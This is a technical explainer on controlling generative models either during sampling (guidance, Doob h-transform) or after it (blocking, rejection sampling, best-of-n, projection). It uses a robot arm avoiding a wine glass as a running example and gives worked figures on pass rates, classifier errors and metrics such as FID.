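# Steering generative models during sampling versus filtering their finished outputs

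## Two places to control a generator: during sampling and after it

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples how to produce new things of the same kind, such as pictures, text, or motions for a robot arm. Many of these models build each output through a sequence of sampling steps, and those that do are called *generators*. An image generator gradually turns random noise into a picture, and a chatbot writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time.

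People who deploy a generator often need its outputs to meet a requirement that wasn't part of its training. They can impose the requirement without changing the trained network, either during sampling or after it. *Mid-sampling steering* changes the intermediate states or the choices made at each sampling step. An *output filter* checks the finished output and then blocks it, draws another, picks the best of several, or repairs it. The *base model* is the generator without steering or a filter.

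This choice arises in an example from *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026), in which a robot arm has learned from demonstrations to open a drawer. Somebody has left a wine glass beside the drawer, and none of the demonstrations included one. The arm must open the drawer without touching the glass, and retraining it for every object that might turn up on a counter is impractical.

### How an output takes shape

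A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, its developers take a clean example, add a random amount of noise, and adjust a neural network until it predicts the noise well from the spoiled version. To generate something new they start from pure noise. The network predicts which part of it is noise, the sampler subtracts a portion of that prediction and usually mixes in a little fresh randomness, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, who applied the method to robot arms, write one step as

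x^(k−1) = α · ( x^k − γ · ε(x^k, k) + fresh noise )

Here x^k is the *noisy state* with k steps still to go, ε is the network's prediction of the noise, and α and γ are numbers from a fixed schedule. Their robots trained with 100 noise levels and sampled in 10 steps. The broad shape of the output settles first and the detail later. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) say that this gradual refinement makes steering possible, because an added push can still change the result for a long stretch of the sampling.

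The network can also estimate the finished sample from any noisy state. Training penalises squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average. In *Predict-Project-Renoise*, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026) therefore write this *clean-sample estimate* as E[x₀ | x_t], the mean of all the clean samples x₀ that the noisy state x_t could still become. Much of the trouble with steering arises because a mean of good samples can be a bad sample. If half of the motions still open to the arm pass ten centimetres to the left of the glass and half pass ten centimetres to the right, their average goes through the glass.

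Flow models do the same job with a velocity in place of a noise prediction. In the common "rectified" version, training picks a noise point x₀ and a real example x₁, draws the straight line between them, and teaches the network to output the velocity x₁ − x₀ at points along that line. (The notation is a trap. Flow papers usually put noise at time 0 and the clean sample at time 1, while diffusion papers often count the other way.) Sampling then means starting at a noise point and following the velocities. The simplest way to do so is Euler's method, which takes N equal steps of size h = 1/N:

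x(t+h) = x(t) + h · v(x(t), t)

Lines from many training pairs pass through or near the same point, so the velocity v is again an average. Following the current velocity to the end gives the clean-sample estimate, x(t) + (1−t) · v, which can run through the glass as a diffusion model's estimate can.

*When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) reports that published robot models of this type take between 4 and 10 Euler steps, and that the larger models lose little or nothing when they take only one. A single step is faster, but *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) points out that a one-step policy has no intermediate states for the usual kind of steering to act on. Its method searches for a better starting noise instead.

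A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the request x and everything written so far, and the sampler draws one and appends it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of the token at step t as p(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_<t stands for the earlier tokens. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. In ordinary sampling a token stays once drawn, whereas a diffusion model revises the entire picture at every step and no part is final until the last. As a result, a half-denoised motion looks like static, while half an answer is ordinary language, so a checker built for finished text will at least run on it.

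Many language models also write a *reasoning trace*, a passage of working inside a marked "think" block, before they answer. The trace is made of ordinary tokens, and the answer's tokens depend on it, so altering the trace can alter the answer before the model starts writing it.

A generator that outputs motion is called a *generative policy*, and each output is usually an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands. In *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026), each command has three numbers for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one to open or close it. A chunk of 16 such commands would hold 112 numbers, and the sampler denoises all of them together. The robot carries out only the first part of the chunk, then takes a new observation and generates another chunk. Chi and colleagues use this scheme to keep the motion consistent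 without making the arm slow to react. A "finished output" on a robot is therefore a brief stretch of movement, not a completed task such as opening a drawer. Under either kind of control, a chunk can be safe in itself but leave the arm in a position from which it cannot continue safely. Bhattacharya and colleagues concede that their method cannot recover from such a position.

### Where steering acts and where a filter acts

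Suppose a model samples one chunk for the arm beside the glass in ten steps. Steering intervenes at some or all of those steps. It might use guidance, which pushes the noisy state in a direction that should move the finished motion away from the glass, and the remaining steps build on the altered state. A filter acts only on the finished chunk. It computes the space that the arm would sweep through and checks whether this overlaps the box that a vision system has placed around the glass. If it does, the filter can halt the arm, request a new chunk, choose a different one from a batch, or use *projection*, which shifts the chunk to the nearest motion that clears the glass.

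Steering can change a motion while the sampler is still generating it, but the finished motion is not yet available to evaluate. Filtering happens after the sampler has done all its computation, when the finished motion can be evaluated but no longer changed.

Several methods fall between steering and filtering, and they can be ordered by how much of the output exists when the control acts. The clearest cases are in text. Yu and colleagues describe any checker for streamed text by its schedule, the list of moments at which it runs. At the extremes, it runs after every token or only once, at the end. Their own system checks each sentence as it ends, holding it back from the user while the language model continues with the next. If a sentence fails the check, the stream can stop there. Like a filter, this kind of check never influences which token comes next, but it can act long before the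 answer is complete, almost as early as steering. It also requires a choice about when to display text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the options: hold text back until the check finishes, which adds delay, or show it at once and accept that some users will see unsafe text before the check catches it.

Methods that stop, go back a little and resume are closer to steering. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tests one that pauses a language model every 32 tokens and asks it whether the text so far is harmful. If the answer is yes, the method discards the last 32 tokens and samples again from the previous checkpoint. The robot sampler of Bhattacharya and colleagues does something similar with motion. It lets the policy finish a chunk, moves an unsafe chunk to the nearest safe one, adds some noise back and reruns the later sampling steps, so that the policy itself produces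 the motion the arm will execute. Such methods inspect finished chunks, as a filter does, and then give the generator a new intermediate state, as steering does. For compute and quality, the label matters less than how much sampling a method repeats and whether the base model produces the final output.

Two other safeguards are applied before sampling begins. The first, retraining, builds the requirement into the network's weights. It can work well on the cases that the training covered, but, as *Lattice* (2026) observes of safety training for language models, each new threat requires another round of optimisation. The second, checking the request, has a complete text to examine. It is useless in the case of the glass, however, because "open the drawer" is an innocent request and the danger comes from one of the ways of carrying it out.

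### The result that both approaches aim at

Steering and filtering have the same ideal result. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model produces output x (for a given request or camera view), and let C be the set of outputs that meet the requirement. The ideal is the base model's own distribution with the violating outputs removed:

p(x | C) = p(x) · 1_C(x) / Pr(C)

The indicator 1_C(x) equals 1 when x meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. The denominator Pr(C) is the *pass rate*, the share of the base model's outputs that meet the requirement unaided. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. Bhattacharya and colleagues target this restricted distribution for robot actions, and Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe target it for physics simulations.

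To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the arm reaches for the drawer by a direct route through the glass 70% of the time, by a route to the left 20% of the time and by a route to the right 10% of the time. The pass rate is 0.3. In the restricted distribution, the direct route has probability zero, the left route 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, and the right route one third. Left is still twice as common as right, and the motions within each route are as varied as before. A control that always sent the arm to the left would be just as safe but would not reproduce the restricted distribution.

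Rejection sampling, which redraws complete outputs until one passes, gives exactly this distribution if the check is right and the number of draws is unlimited. Steering could also produce it if we knew the *value function*, which is the probability that the finished output will pass, given what the sampler has generated so far. In the invented case, that probability is 0.3 on average at the start and climbs towards 1 once the noisy state has settled on the left-hand route. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe show that, for a diffusion model, the exact correction at each step points towards noisy states from which a pass is more likely. In practice this probability is unknown, and much of the difference between steering methods is in how they estimate it.

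The formula assumes a *constraint*, a requirement that an output either meets or violates, such as the arm not touching the glass. A *preference*, such as keeping the gripper roughly upright while it carries a full cup, can be met to different degrees. A yes-or-no constraint provides no slope to show which way to move, since one centimetre into the glass and five centimetres into it both score zero. Steering methods that need a slope must therefore substitute a smooth cost that rises as the arm approaches the glass, which discourages contact but does not rule it out. For a true preference, the natural counterpart of the formula replaces the indicator with a weight that shrinks as the cost grows.

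Some constraints in physics are exact equalities, such as the conservation of mass. A generator with continuous outputs satisfies an exact equality with probability zero, so the formula would divide by zero. In practice, people accept any output within a small stated tolerance. C can also be hard to define. A camera system can roughly locate the glass, but the only working definition of "unsafe image" or "harmful answer" is usually a classifier with a threshold. Even a control that enforces that definition perfectly will deliver outputs the classifier accepts by mistake.

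Aiming only for safety and ignoring p(x) would allow useless outputs. An arm that never moves will never touch the glass, a blank image contains nothing objectionable, and a chatbot that refuses every request writes nothing harmful. The restricted distribution gives such outputs very little probability, since a base model trained on demonstrations of opening drawers almost never generates a chunk in which the arm stands still. Bhattacharya and colleagues say an action should be both safe and plausible, meaning likely under the policy. An implausible action may avoid the glass but miss the handle. It may also be jerky, or move the arm into a posture that no demonstration covered, and the next chunk has to start from there. This movement away from what the base model learned is called *distribution shift*.

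Plausibility is only as good a guide as the base model. If the glass stands directly in front of the handle and every learned route hits the glass, the restricted distribution is empty or nearly empty, and the system should stop and call somebody. The formula doesn't include that step, so the system's builders have to add it.

### What the measurements mean and what they can hide

*Constraint satisfaction* is the share of outputs that meet the constraint. Used alone, this metric gives the motionless robot a high score. It can also overstate a method's performance when evaluators score outputs with the same classifier that steered or filtered them, because violations the classifier misses count as successes.

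*Task success* is the share of attempts that achieve their purpose, such as opening a drawer. Robotics papers often combine task success and safety into a safe success rate, which counts only attempts that finish the task without a violation. This combined rate doesn't show why the other attempts failed. A method that fails 40 times in 100 may have broken 40 glasses or may have stopped harmlessly 40 times.

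*Likelihood under the base model* is the usual measure of plausibility. Researchers compute log p(x) for each output, often divide by the number of dimensions, and average. For images, a higher likelihood does not mean a better output. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that seeks out the most likely images under a diffusion model. It produced cartoon-like drawings and blurs that ordinary sampling never returns, even though the models' training data contained no cartoons. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) kept the 10,000 most likely of 12,000 generated images and found that the selection favoured simple pictures with clean backgrounds, regardless of quality. It is safer to compare scores with those of the base model's own ordinary outputs. A score far below that range is a warning sign, and one far above it is a reason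 to inspect the outputs. Averages can also mislead, because a few extremely improbable outputs can dominate them.

*FID*, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far one set of images lies from another. An image-recognition network converts every image into a list of numbers. For each set one computes the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together, and then

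FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means closer. Everything apart from the means and covariances drops out, so, as *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) shows, a bell-shaped cloud of points and a solid cube can be at distance zero. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, pushed the weakness to an absurd conclusion by adjusting random noise until its mean and covariance matched those of a reference set of photographs. The noise scored 24.7, while real photographs outside the reference set scored 58.6. FID also gives the same kind of number whether a set has become less varied or more so, and it shifts with the sample size and the choice of recognition network. For judging controls there is a further catch. A filter that removes a whole class of pictures changes the set on purpose, so its FID against an unfiltered reference can rise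 even when it has done its job perfectly.

*Model calls* count how many times the network runs to produce one output. The count is easy to compare across computers, but it leaves out the checker, the search for the nearest safe motion, and the extra work of computing gradients through the network. *Latency* is how long the user or robot waits. It depends on the hardware, and an average hides occasional long waits, which are a serious problem for methods that redraw until an output passes. Neither measure can replace the other. When Sujit and colleagues cut one robot model from ten sampling steps to one, its latency fell only from 80 to 50 milliseconds.

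*Wrongly blocked outputs* are acceptable outputs that a filter stops, normally reported as a share of all acceptable outputs. The corresponding fault in steering is an *unnecessary intervention*, a change to an output that would have passed without it. This is harder to count because nobody sees what the generator would have produced without steering. Even a low rate of wrongful blocking can stop more good outputs than bad ones. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are unsafe and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, it stops 495 good outputs and at most 100 bad ones. For streamed text, the rate also depends on the number of checks. Yu and colleagues count a safe response as wrongly flagged if any check along the way flags it, so twenty independent checks, each with a 1% error rate, would flag about 18% of safe responses.

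*Success under attack* concerns *circumvention*, the deliberate attempt to obtain an output that a safeguard should prevent. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of this rate compare different things. One study may allow a single attempt per request while another counts the best of many, and studies may also differ in their judges, their harmful requests or what the attacker knows. The number of attempts alone can change the result greatly. An attack that works 5% of the time on one try will succeed at least once in fifty independent tries about 92% of the time, so an accurate single-attempt rate can greatly understate the risk from attackers who try repeatedly.

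## Checking finished outputs: blocking, redrawing, ranking and repairing

An output filter needs only the generator's finished outputs, so it works even on a model available solely through an online service. The check can be any program that accepts or rejects an output, and it needs no gradient. Auditors can label a sample of the stored outputs by hand and compare their labels with the stored verdicts to see how often the check was wrong. Engineers can replace the check without changing the generator. But a filter does not make the generator produce acceptable outputs more often, so anyone planning one should first measure how often it does.

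### Measuring the pass rate

One can estimate the pass rate by drawing several hundred outputs under the conditions of real use, having people or a trusted test label them, and dividing the number of passes by the total. If 17 of 1,000 outputs pass, the estimate is 1.7%, but another thousand would have given a somewhat different count. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a 95% interval around a proportion, gives a range from about 1.1% to 2.7%, so the average number of draws per accepted output could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 94. If none of 100 outputs passes, one can say only that the rate is probably below 3%, which is compatible with one success in 35 draws and with no success ever.

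Averaging pass rates over different requests can mislead even more. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. In fact, ten tries solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a robot policy with a 30% pass rate across ten kitchens might pass every time in three of them and never in the other seven, where redrawing would not help.

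The labelled sample can also be used to measure how good the check is, by estimating the share of acceptable outputs it accepts and the share of violating outputs it accepts by mistake. Both rates depend on the generator as well as the check. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the original unit tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. For checks that give a score, resetting the threshold for each generator removed this kind of difference, but pass/fail tests have no threshold to reset. With either kind of check, a team that upgrades its generator has to measure its old filter again.

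### Blocking

The simplest response to a failed check is to return nothing or a stock refusal. This takes only one draw per request, and if the check is right, the outputs that pass follow the restricted distribution exactly. The remaining requests go unanswered. At a pass rate of 1.7%, that means 983 requests in 1,000, so blocking makes sense only where violations are rare.

Classifier errors matter even there. In the earlier case of 10,000 outputs, 1% of them unsafe, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones blocks 495 of them. Suppose it also catches 90% of the unsafe ones, so that ten pass. The unsafe share of what users receive falls from 1% to about 0.11%, but 85% of the 585 blocked outputs were safe. A stricter threshold would let fewer unsafe outputs through but block more safe ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm one unsafe output does, which the error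 rates don't measure.

These results also depend on how many of the outputs are unsafe before filtering. If half of the 10,000 outputs were unsafe, perhaps because many users were trying to provoke them, the same classifier would pass 500 unsafe outputs and 4,750 safe ones. Almost one in ten delivered outputs would then be unsafe, even though the classifier's error rates had not changed.

Filtering outputs without redrawing the rejected ones can make a system worse at its job. Iyengar tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, using an AI agent that writes patches and a language model that judges them. With one attempt per fault, blocking the patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of faults resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent did not replace them.

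A moving machine needs a fallback when its filter blocks a command, because it cannot simply do nothing. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter for vehicles that samples many possible continuations from where a command would lead before the vehicle carries it out. If at least one is safe, the command goes ahead and the filter stores that continuation. Otherwise the vehicle follows the last safe plan it stored, such as braking to a stop. The filter can therefore block a command that is harmless in itself but leaves no safe way to continue. Sampling many continuations also limits unnecessary overrides. If 5% of the continuations in the sampling distribution were safe, 100 independent draws would all be unsafe only about 0.6% of the time. The filter can still override a command unnecessarily when the sampler would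 hardly ever produce the safe continuations.

### Redrawing until one passes

Rejection sampling replaces the blocked output with a fresh one and repeats until something passes. Write p, without an argument, for the pass rate Pr(C). The sampler delivers a particular acceptable output x on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k produces x, which has probability (1−p)^(k−1) · p(x). Summing over all k gives

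p(x) · [ 1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + … ] = p(x) / p

This is the restricted distribution. The filter never alters an output, so the accepted outputs keep the base model's proportions, including the two-to-one ratio in favor of the left-hand route past the wine glass.

Redrawing until an output passes the check takes a random number of draws, with an average of 1/p, where p is the chance that a single draw passes. At p = 1.7%, the average is about 59 draws, and the chance that 100 draws all fail is 0.983^100, or 18%.

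| Pass rate | Average draws per accepted output | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one | Chance that 100 draws yield nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | practically zero |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 0.003% |
| 1.7% | 59 | 175 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 90% |

For a diffusion model that takes ten steps per output, 59 draws take 590 model calls, nearly all of them for outputs that the filter rejects. Drawing in parallel shortens the wait but saves no computation. In practice every system caps the number of draws, so its builders have to decide what the system does when it reaches the cap without an acceptable output, which is the same problem that blocking raises.

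All of this assumes a perfect check. Let τ be the share of acceptable outputs that the check accepts and f the share of violating outputs that it accepts. A single draw is both acceptable and accepted with probability a = τp, and the check accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = τp + f(1−p). Iyengar shows that the chance of delivering an acceptable output within N draws is

S_N = (a/s) · ( 1 − (1−s)^N )

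The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted outputs that are acceptable, and it does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the check accepts at least one output, and it approaches 1 as N grows. For the classifier above, with 99% of outputs safe, a/s is 99.9%. If the same classifier (τ = 0.95, f = 0.10) checked a constraint with a pass rate of 1.7%, a/s would drop to 14%. The sampler would stop after about 9 draws instead of 59, but six in seven of the outputs it delivered would be violations. For nine in ten to be acceptable, the check would have to miss fewer than 0.2% of violations. A geometric collision test on a well-measured scene might manage that, but a classifier for harmful content is unlikely to.

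Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programs. They redrew until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on it. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that turned out to be wrong, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited draws. (GPT-4o's mistakes slip past the tests more often, as Iyengar found, but it makes so few that they are still a smaller share of what passes.)

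Stroebl and his co-authors then counted each correct program as a gain and each wrong one that passed as a loss. Even ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero when the loss from a wrong program exceeded the gain from a correct one. This is because easy tasks produce an accepted program within the first few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong. Similarly, in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the gap between automatic and manual marking of mathematical answers remained as the number of attempts increased.

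Running the check several times and taking a majority vote helps only if the mistakes differ from one run to the next. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges. On the MATH-500 problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, did no better than one call. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls raised the share of correct deliveries by 4.8 percentage points when the system could choose among 64 candidates. Nothing about the judges predicts whether voting will help, so it has to be tested on the labelled sample.

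### Drawing n and keeping the best

Ranking, or *best-of-n*, draws a fixed number of outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The amount of computation is known in advance, and the score can express a preference. However, ranking does not guarantee that the chosen output satisfies a constraint. At a pass rate of 1.7%, a batch of 16 contains no acceptable output 76% of the time, and ranking still selects one, so the selected output needs a separate check.

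Ranking also changes the distribution among acceptable outputs, because it favours high scores. Researchers measure the change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output, take the logarithm of its probability under the new procedure divided by its probability under the base model, then average over the outputs that the new procedure delivers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

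KL(best-of-n ‖ base) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16 the bound is about 1.84 nats. The log n term appears because best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as before. It can return only outputs it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given output in n tries is at most n times its base probability.

Beirami and his co-authors refute earlier papers' use of this formula as the exact value of the divergence. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is close to exact when the base model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as with long texts.

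For rejection sampling, the divergence from the base model is exactly log(1/p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1.7%, that is 4.07 nats. No method that always meets the constraint can have a smaller divergence, so the large figure reflects how much of the base model's behaviour the constraint rules out.

Both methods can also use the same score. Suppose one system keeps the best of 16 outputs, while another redraws until the score passes a threshold that one output in 16 reaches, so that both use 16 draws on average. By the formulas in Beirami and colleagues, the threshold system's output beats an ordinary draw 96.9% of the time, against at most 94.1% for best-of-16. It also moves further from the base model, by 2.77 nats against 1.84. Redrawing to a threshold thus gives higher scores for the same average computation, although best-of-n gives higher scores when both methods move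 equally far from the base model.

So far the score has been trustworthy. In practice it usually comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict how good people would find an output, and it makes mistakes. As n grows, the search turns up better outputs, but it also turns up more outputs that the reward model overrates, and ranking prefers exactly those. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the resulting loss in true quality. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

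loss ≲ C/n + √(n · ε²)

Here C is small when the base model often produces good outputs, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary outputs. The first term falls as n grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output. The second rises because selection can make the outputs that the reward model misjudges most up to n times as common, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to n. If the typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected error on the selected output can be as large as 0.04 at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 1,024. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like the second term, so this growth isn't just an artefact of a loose bound. Some intermediate n is best, but the best value can vary between requests and nobody knows it beforehand.

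How much this matters depends on the scorer. In one of their experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answered school arithmetic questions, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. Compared with the base model answering once, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the weakest reward model and 13.1% higher with the strongest.

Their remedy is to choose partly at random instead of taking the top scorer. The method uses a batch of draws to set a cutoff, then accepts an output with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting limits how much more likely any output can become, whatever the number of draws, and they prove that the method's guarantee then holds however large n grows. With the weakest reward model, the method finished about level with the base model, 0.9% above it, while plain best-of-n finished 5.6% below.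 With the strongest, it finished 12.4% above the base model, slightly worse than best-of-n. The method therefore protects against a bad scorer, and a builder with a good one has less reason to use it.

### Repairing the output

Redrawing discards a failed output even when it only just failed. Projection keeps it and moves it to the nearest point that meets the constraint:

P(x) = the x′ in C that minimises ‖x′ − x‖

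Outputs that already pass stay as they are. The others all move to the boundary of the permitted set, which is harmless if they were close to it. For example, a joint angle half a degree over its limit is set to the limit, and the motion is otherwise unchanged.

In the drawer example, though, 70% of the motions run straight through the glass. Projection would push each of them sideways until the arm just cleared the glass. The restricted distribution puts almost no probability on motions that close to the glass, because the acceptable motions the policy generates swing well to the left or right.

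Bhattacharya and colleagues isolated this effect in a two-dimensional test. They trained a policy whose outputs form two equal clusters and placed a disk over the left one. Of 500 draws, 241 landed in the blocked cluster. Rejection sampling moved 92.5% of these to the open cluster and left their typical likelihood almost unchanged. Projection moved none of them to the open cluster. Its outputs were all safe, but they sat at the edge of the disk, where the policy's density was typically about 35 times lower than at the original draws. Projection needed 100 model calls per output and rejection 284, a modest difference because about half of all draws passed. With a pass rate of 1.7%, rejection would need nearly sixty times as many calls as projection, which would make it more tempting to accept projection's implausible outputs.

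*DiRecT* (2026), another robot-planning paper, raises the same complaint, citing Christopher and colleagues' observation that projecting after sampling can carry outputs far from what the model learned. Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, add that projection can take a lot of computation when an output has many dimensions and the permitted set has an awkward shape. The space around a glass is such a set. A motion that hits the glass can have two equally near ways out, and a numerical solver may settle for a point that is only locally the nearest, or stop just short of the boundary. When Bhattacharya and colleagues had to resort to projection with a real robot arm, the repaired motions still overlapped the obstacle by a median of 9.7 millimetres, so repaired outputs need to be checked again.

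For exact equalities such as the conservation of mass, repair is the only one of the four responses that can work, because redrawing would never end. Text is much harder to repair because it has no natural measure of distance for finding the nearest acceptable answer. Repairing it usually means asking a language model to rewrite the offending passage, and the rewrite is a new sample with its own probability of passing the check.

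## Steering a diffusion or flow sampler with a gradient

When only 1.7% of outputs pass the filter, redrawing uses nearly all its computation on rejected outputs. Guidance tries to avoid this waste by pushing each noisy state towards an output that will pass. The exact push follows from Bayes' rule, and many problems in practice come from poor estimates of the value function.

### The exact correction

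The *score* is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy state, so it points towards likelier noisy states. It equals the diffusion model's predicted noise multiplied by a known negative factor. Ordinary sampling follows the score of the distribution of all noisy states. To produce only outputs in the permitted set C, the sampler should instead follow the score of the distribution of noisy states that end in C.

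Let h_t(x) be the value function, the probability that the noisy state x, at step t, ends as an output in C. By Bayes' rule,

p_t(x | C) = p_t(x) · h_t(x) / Pr(C)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of log Pr(C) is zero because Pr(C) does not depend on x. That leaves

∇ log p_t(x | C) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x)

The base model supplies the first term, and the second is the push. Mathematicians call this change to a random process the *Doob h-transform*. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, prove that even for a hard yes-or-no constraint, the sampler samples from the restricted distribution if the score and h are exact and the starting noise has the right distribution. Real samplers start from ordinary noise instead, which adds an error that shrinks to zero as the starting state approaches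 pure noise.

They also write the push in a form that is easier to picture:

∇ log h_t(x) = √ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ( E[x₀ | x, C] − E[x₀ | x] )

Here ᾱ_t measures how much of the clean sample remains in the noisy state, from 1 with no noise to almost 0 at the start of sampling. The push runs from the average of all the samples the state could still become to the average of the acceptable ones. If a half-formed arm motion could still go through the wine glass or to its left, the push is to the left. Once every possible motion avoids the glass, the two averages are the same and the push is zero.

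A flow model needs the same correction in the form of a velocity. With noise at time 0 and the clean sample at time 1, the steered velocity is v + ((1−t)/t) · ∇ log h. (The factor is infinite at t = 0, but h is flat there and the product stays finite.)

### Estimating the correction

The most direct approach is to train a classifier on noisy states. Its developers take labelled examples, add random amounts of noise, and train the network to predict the label from the spoiled version. Its predicted probability then serves as h, and the sampler replaces the noise prediction ε with

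ε − γ · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log h_t(x_t)

The guidance strength γ is 1 in the exact formula. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) notes that practitioners usually set it higher, which makes samples more convincing but less varied. An ordinary image classifier is unsuitable for guidance because it was not trained on partly denoised images.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed the classifier. The developers train a single network with a label or prompt c, but during training they sometimes replace c with a blank, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without the condition. Bayes' rule makes the difference between the two predictions a stand-in for the classifier's gradient, and the sampler uses

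ε(x_t, blank) + s · ( ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, blank) )

Setting s = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, and a larger s exaggerates the condition's effect. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that DiT-XL/2, an image model, improved from an FID of 9.62 to 2.27 at s = 1.5. Using a larger s takes two network evaluations per step instead of one. Most text-to-image systems use this method to follow prompts, and some also use it to push away from a prompt that describes unwanted content. However, the network must have learned the condition in training, so the method can't handle a new one such as "avoid the box around this particular glass".

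For a requirement of that kind, engineers often write a penalty for finished outputs, such as the depth to which the arm would enter the box. They evaluate it at the clean-sample estimate and differentiate the result back through the generator to find how to change the noisy state. This requires no extra training, and the box can move between chunks. However, each step needs a backward pass through the generator, which a small separate classifier avoids. A more serious problem is that the penalty for an average outcome can differ greatly from the average penalty over the outcomes. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, call this difference the Jensen gap.

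### How the clean-sample estimate fails

One number is enough to show the failure. Suppose the clean data takes only the values −1 and +1, equally often, and the constraint forbids outputs between −0.3 and 0.3. The base model never breaks this rule. Now add noise of variance 1 to get a noisy state x_t. The odds of +1 against −1 are e^(x_t) to e^(−x_t), so the clean-sample estimate is

E[x₀ | x_t] = ( e^(x_t) − e^(−x_t) ) / ( e^(x_t) + e^(−x_t) ) = tanh(x_t)

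At x_t = 0.2, the finished output will be +1 with probability 60% and −1 otherwise. The estimate is tanh(0.2), about 0.20, which lies inside the forbidden zone. A cost evaluated there is positive, and its gradient pushes the state. But both possible outcomes are safe, so h = 1 and log h = 0 everywhere, and exact guidance would not push the state at all.

The estimate lands in the forbidden zone whenever x_t is between about −0.31 and 0.31, which happens for 15% of noisy states at this noise level. Every resulting push is unnecessary. A push from 0.2 to 0.31 also raises the chance of finishing at +1 from 60% to 65%. In this symmetrical case, the shifts to the right and left cancel over many samples. They may not cancel for the arm, which takes the left-hand route twice as often as the right-hand one, so guidance could change how often it takes each route without making any motion safer.

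The opposite error is more dangerous. Keep the same data but forbid everything above 0.5. At x_t = 0.2 the estimate of 0.20 is now allowed, and a cost that is zero outside the forbidden region gives no push at all, although 60% of the outcomes are violations. The only acceptable outcome is −1, so the exact push is −1 − 0.20 = −1.20, firmly to the left. (With this way of adding noise, the factor in front is one over the noise variance, or 1.)

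The estimate improves as the noise falls. With a noise variance of 0.1, the same x_t of 0.2 gives tanh(2), or 0.96, close to the value the sample will take. By then, though, the outcome is nearly fixed and harder to change.

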